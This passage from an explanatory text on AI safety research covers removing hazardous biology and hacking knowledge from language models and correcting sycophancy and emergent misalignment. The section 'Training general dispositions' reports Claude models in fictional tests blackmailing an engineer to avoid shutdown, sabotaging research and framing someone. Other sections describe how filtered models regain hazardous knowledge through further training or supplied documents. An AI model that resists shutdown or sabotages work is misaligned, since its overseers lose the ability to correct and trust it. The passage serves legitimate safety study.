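A more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers compared masking with two filters, one that left out biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. Since differences in prediction error are hard to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well:

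| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

After masking, the model had about as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model with 1% of the training. The loss of general knowledge was 5%, or 6% by another figure in the paper. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they were trained on the remaining text with the same amount of computation.

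In this table the simpler filter looks preferable, because it removed almost as much biology as masking did and did much less harm to neighbouring subjects. But Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models learn more from each document, so the few hazardous documents that a filter misses could matter more. Their experiments are too small to test this.

Masking made the lost knowledge harder to restore than RMU did. A model treated with RMU regained its original performance on biology after 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million, and the model without biology articles needed 85 million. The masked model was slightly worse in general, which might have slowed its relearning, so the researchers also compared it with partly trained filtered models that were equally weak. In that comparison, it took about as long to recover as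 the model without biology articles. But its error fell faster at first, so some of the biology may have been removed only shallowly.

One training run can also produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the reserved weights for everyone else. But with strict masking, even the complete model was poor at biology, and an ordinary model could match it with 85% less computation. In a looser version, which reserved more neurons and let biology text update some of the shared weights, that figure was 30%. Deleting the reserved weights raised the figures to 99% for strict masking and 88% for the looser version. Biology was therefore harder to remove when the model had learned it well, although the two versions differ in too many ways to say exactly why.

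All these results measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, so the experiments do not show directly that a dangerous capability is gone.

### Leaving the material out

With filtering, the developer doesn't need to find where a network stores a capability, because the relevant documents are removed before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless,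 and dropped only 5.0% there. Filtering added less than 1% to training computation.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also tested the models on 1,076 questions without showing the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on these, and on the multiple-choice questions they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

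The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

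O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much. It is about 0.05% of the original training, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They suspect good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering does not help when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because they had lost particular facts but could still read a technical text and use it. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no defence or combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given the abstracts. A developer who keeps the weights private could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted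 users access to a database of the missing facts.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with a tendency to produce toxic text, which requires no particular facts and which filtering has not reliably prevented. Hacking is a mixed case because it may require knowledge of specific attacks but also depends on programming, and a developer would not want to filter out all code.

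### Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model, while trying to keep the model's general coding skill. The company filtered both the training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot intended to publish the weights and did not want them to advance what AI can do in hacking.

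Moonshot then tested whether the model could find and exploit real flaws in software. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts served Moonshot's purpose in one respect, by keeping K3.1 Pro's score below the 85.7% scored by a rival open model from DeepSeek.

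But most of the capability remained. The cuts removed 9.5 points, and the released model was still 47.7 points ahead of K3. The natural explanation is that a model can find many flaws without special training in attacks if it can read unfamiliar code, run programs and correct its own mistakes. If so, hacking is like the earlier example of a dangerous task made from harmless skills, and filtering removes only the specialized part of the capability.

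The comparison with K3 cannot establish this, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If the base had already learned about cyberattacks from its original training text, filtering later training data could not have removed that knowledge. The filter may also have missed relevant material. In either case, the model would still have some specialized knowledge, and its high score would be weaker evidence of general coding skill.

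The comparison between 81% and 90.5% is better controlled, since the two versions were similar apart from the cuts. The success rate fell by about a tenth, but the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, so the size of the gap depends on which rate is used. The unfiltered version was also close to the maximum score, so a harder test might have shown a larger gap.

To find out how much hacking depends on general coding skill, one would need the four measurements in the interaction formula:

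| | With cyberattack material | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With general coding training | 90.5% | 81% |
| Without general coding training | Unknown | Unknown |

K3 does not belong in the bottom row, because it also had some general coding training, though less. If both unknown scores were close to zero, cyberattack material would be of little use without coding skill. If the score for cyberattack material alone were high, the model would have two partly interchangeable routes to the same capability. Training another version with an equal amount of ordinary code removed would show whether the 9.5 points were due to the subject of the missing data or just to its quantity. Comparing all the versions on harmless programming tasks would show how much the cuts reduced ordinary programming ability.

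### Whether experts separate capabilities

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it might seem to have separate parts already. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, it has 896 experts for its router to choose from and two shared experts, with 16 active at a time. If a few of the 896 specialized in hacking, a developer could delete them.

This design doesn't guarantee such specialization. The router learns to choose whichever experts reduce the model's errors, and these may divide the work by grammar, by type of token or in some way that is hard to describe simply. Developers also usually train the router to spread the work evenly, which can work against a division by subject. Every token also passes through the same attention layers, which deleting an expert would leave unchanged.

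A developer can instead assign subjects to experts. Cloud and colleagues also tested, in their experiment with children's stories, a model with one expert in each layer for forest stories and another for everything else. Deleting the forest experts worked only when the researchers had labelled every forest story. With incomplete labels, the model predicted forest stories better after the deletion than before. The other experts had learned from the unlabelled forest stories as well as from the much larger set of other stories. Because only one expert per layer handled each story, the forest experts could not learn from the unlabelled forest stories.

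Experts that work together can avoid this problem. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach a diamond on a grid of 25 squares that also contained a ghost. In most episodes, the training program had no data on which of the two the agent had reached. The agent had one expert for the diamond, one for the ghost, and a small network that mixed their outputs. When the program had the result, it updated only the matching expert, and otherwise it updated both. With results available for only 5% of squares, the diamond expert alone did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information.

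The grid is far simpler than a language model, and the method works only if one expert can act sensibly without the other. For a model such as K3, a first test would be to delete the experts most active during hacking tasks and compare the damage with the damage from deleting equally active experts chosen at random. If harmless programming suffered as much as hacking, the experts would not have separated the two abilities.

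## Correcting one unsafe behaviour without disturbing the rest

Developers often want to change how a model behaves without removing anything it can do. A model that agrees with a user's mistaken diagnosis may well be able to give the right one, and its developer just wants it to do so. A developer who attempts a targeted fix assumes that the fault has a cause inside the model, that she can find it and change it with predictable results, and that she can do this without changing anything else.

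### Finding, changing and certifying

Debugging a language model would ideally have three stages: localization, intervention and certification. The localization stage includes searching for counterexamples, such as prompts that produce the fault while the supposed mechanism is inactive.

Intervention means changing the mechanism so that the fault disappears on a stated set of prompts and nothing else changes on that set. Locating the mechanism correctly doesn't guarantee this, because backup components may reproduce the fault and other behaviours may depend on the same mechanism. Hase and colleagues also found that locating a fact hardly helps in editing it.

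Certification means proving that the fix works for every prompt in the set. Testing a sample of prompts cannot prove this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. A mathematical proof might cover all the inputs to a small component, but no existing technique can cover everything a user might type into a large model. None of the fixes below has been certified.

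### Several kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. Researchers usually measure it with a single score. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, argue that a single score hides several mechanisms. They wrote personas for three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving in to avoid conflict. They then had the model Gemma-2-9B-it respond to 948 situations under each persona and under a neutral one.

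The modes are hard to tell apart by their answers alone. A language model acting as judge recognized the flattering persona 72% of the time but the conflict-avoiding one only 18.7%, about the rate expected from guessing among the five options. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. But each persona had its own instructions, which would leave traces in the activations anyway. When there were no personas and only the situations differed, the classifier was still right 96.7% of the time, though the wording of the situations may have helped it.

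Ablation provides better evidence. Jain and colleagues tested the 96 attention heads in six of the model's layers. Ablating any one of 26 heads disrupted the warm mode more than 1.5 times as much as the other two modes, flattery and conflict avoidance. No head was selective for either of those two, which seem to rely on heads that all three modes share.

A developer who studied sycophancy only in warm, supportive conversations might find some of those 26 heads and build a fix around them. If 80% of the sycophantic answers in her test came from the warm mode, a fix that eliminated all of those answers would cut her sycophancy score by 80%, yet it might do nothing when a user gets the model to agree by threatening a quarrel.

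Jain and colleagues also ablated several heads at once. The table shows the joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects.

| Heads ablated | Warmth | Flattery | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six priority heads | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Top ten | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.27 |

The combined effect of the ten heads is roughly the sum of their individual effects for warmth and more than the sum for the other modes. For the six heads, the combined effect is far less than the sum. Jain and colleagues interpret the low ratios of combined effect to summed effects as a sign that the heads compensate for one another. But backup heads raise this ratio, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

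The measure, KL divergence, may explain much of this. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. If two heads each shift the logits by 1 in the same direction, their separate effects are 1 and 1 and their joint effect is 4, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is 2. If they shift the logits in opposite directions, the joint effect is 0, and so is the ratio. The ratios for pairs of heads ranged from 0.16 to 1.74, so all of them could occur even if the heads' contributions to the logits added up.

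A fix can also work without acting on the cause. Adding eight directions associated with flattery to the activations of a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour. Removing such directions from a flattering run had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. These directions are therefore enough to produce flattery, but the model can flatter without them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

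Some faults spread far beyond the behaviour a developer trained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*, using "emergent" in yet another sense, to mean a broad change that the narrow training data did not seem to call for.

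Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of the misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, and found ten features that strongly control the misalignment. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from the retrained models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

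The ten features have different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could produce those errors. So "misalignment", like "sycophancy", may be one label for several things. Still, fairly few features are involved. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted only 7% to 27% of features in four models, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift.

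Attention heads show some concentration too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice and picked the five most influential heads in each. Three of the five were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's five heads with those of the original model, and compared the result with replacing random heads from the same layers:

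| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement clearly reduces misalignment but leaves a good deal of it. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact percentages may not hold for other questions.

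Nadaf's experiments suggest that the cause of the misalignment exists before the harmful training begins. Nadaf ran the same answers through an untouched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-versus-careful directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

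The timing of the fix mattered a lot. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, the misalignment fell by only about a third. Three attempts to edit it out of the finished weights also failed. After one of them, about 97% of the signal was back in the directions the edit was supposed to clear.

The successful fix also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. That may be welcome, but a related restriction on the weights made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request, which a novelist might want it to do. All these results come from one model.

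This evidence partly supports both localization and the whole-network view. The cause is compact, since a few directions in Qwen's 5,120-dimensional residual stream have a large effect. But a direction, unlike an attention head, has no single location in the network. Many components can write to it and read from it, so one change can alter answers about medicine, money and politics together. A direction may therefore be easy to find but unsuitable for correcting only one kind of answer.

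Retraining can make the broad misalignment disappear just as quickly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that training on insecure code had made misaligned and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, which a check of its general conduct alone would have missed.

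### Side effects of steering and editing

The experiments that add or subtract a persona's direction are examples of *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, an average of 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, but steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

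The side effects often depend on which of two behaviours the developer steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The similarity between two steering directions therefore cannot predict all their side effects, because it is the same whichever one the developer applies.

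A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between long, explanatory answers and short ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects. Ong and colleagues also used the unsteered model to predict whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease, and were right 68% to 78% of the time.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering three models towards unrelated traits made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Removing one learned component from each steering direction brought refusals back to about their original level or better and mostly kept the intended effect, so at least this side effect could be separated from the intended one.

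Changing a single fact can affect many others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models to believe false statements, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then tested facts up to five links away from the changed ones, where a link could be a shared person or place. The models gave wrong answers on about 36% of the facts they had previously got right. Errors were most likely on facts whose answers appear in many other facts. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with hundreds of questions, so the figure may not apply to methods that edit a few chosen weights.

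Those methods have side effects too, sometimes on facts with no obvious connection to the edited one. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found that editing one fact disturbs another more if the model represented the two similarly before the edit. For five editing methods and three models, the rank correlation between similarity and disturbance was 0.70 to 0.92. The researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of disturbances, which may make the correlations higher than for random pairs. Still, a developer could use the similarity to decide which facts to check after an edit.

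### Training general dispositions

A developer can also try to use the spread of a fix instead of containing it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* with a serious fault in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did such things after different kinds of training.

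| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the kinds below | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The last kind of training worked as well as the one above it while using about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though it was much less similar to the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test raised the test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere, which made the test less useful for detecting the underlying fault.

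The content of the advice mattered as much as its distance from the test. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

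This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, since a narrow set of good examples improves conduct in many situations. The developer does not need to find a mechanism, but she has less control over what changes. Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### Testing fixes together

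The same training can also have different results in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models learned from different documents about the values they should have, then received identical alignment training. The models adopted different values. The effect of a fix is therefore not a constant that a developer can measure once and add to the effects of other fixes.

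The combined effect of many edits can badly damage a model. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) tested successive edits meant to teach models about changes in programming interfaces. In most settings, models edited with four of the methods solved none of the problems, even with five attempts at each, and they also did worse on unrelated tasks. Models edited with the best method still solved 52% to 58%. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for older methods after 4,000 edits, although its own method largely preserved general abilities by keeping the model close to its original state.

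Developers should test a fix together with all the others they plan to release. Suppose a fix for sycophancy and a fix for deception each lower a model's score on a programming test by 1 point, but together they lower it by 8. The interaction accounts for 6 of those points, and only a joint test would reveal it. Testing every combination of ten fixes is rarely practical, but a developer can start with 11 tests: one with all ten fixes, and ten that each leave out a different fix. Leaving a fix out shows whether it still helps, or still does harm, when the rest are present.

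The developer should also test the fix on cases other than the ones she used to find the fault. For sycophancy, that means prompts in which the user flatters, pleads or threatens, on subjects and in formats she didn't use when designing the fix. She should keep some of these prompts out of all training and tuning, because if she keeps adjusting the fix until it passes a test, she will eventually fit it to that test.
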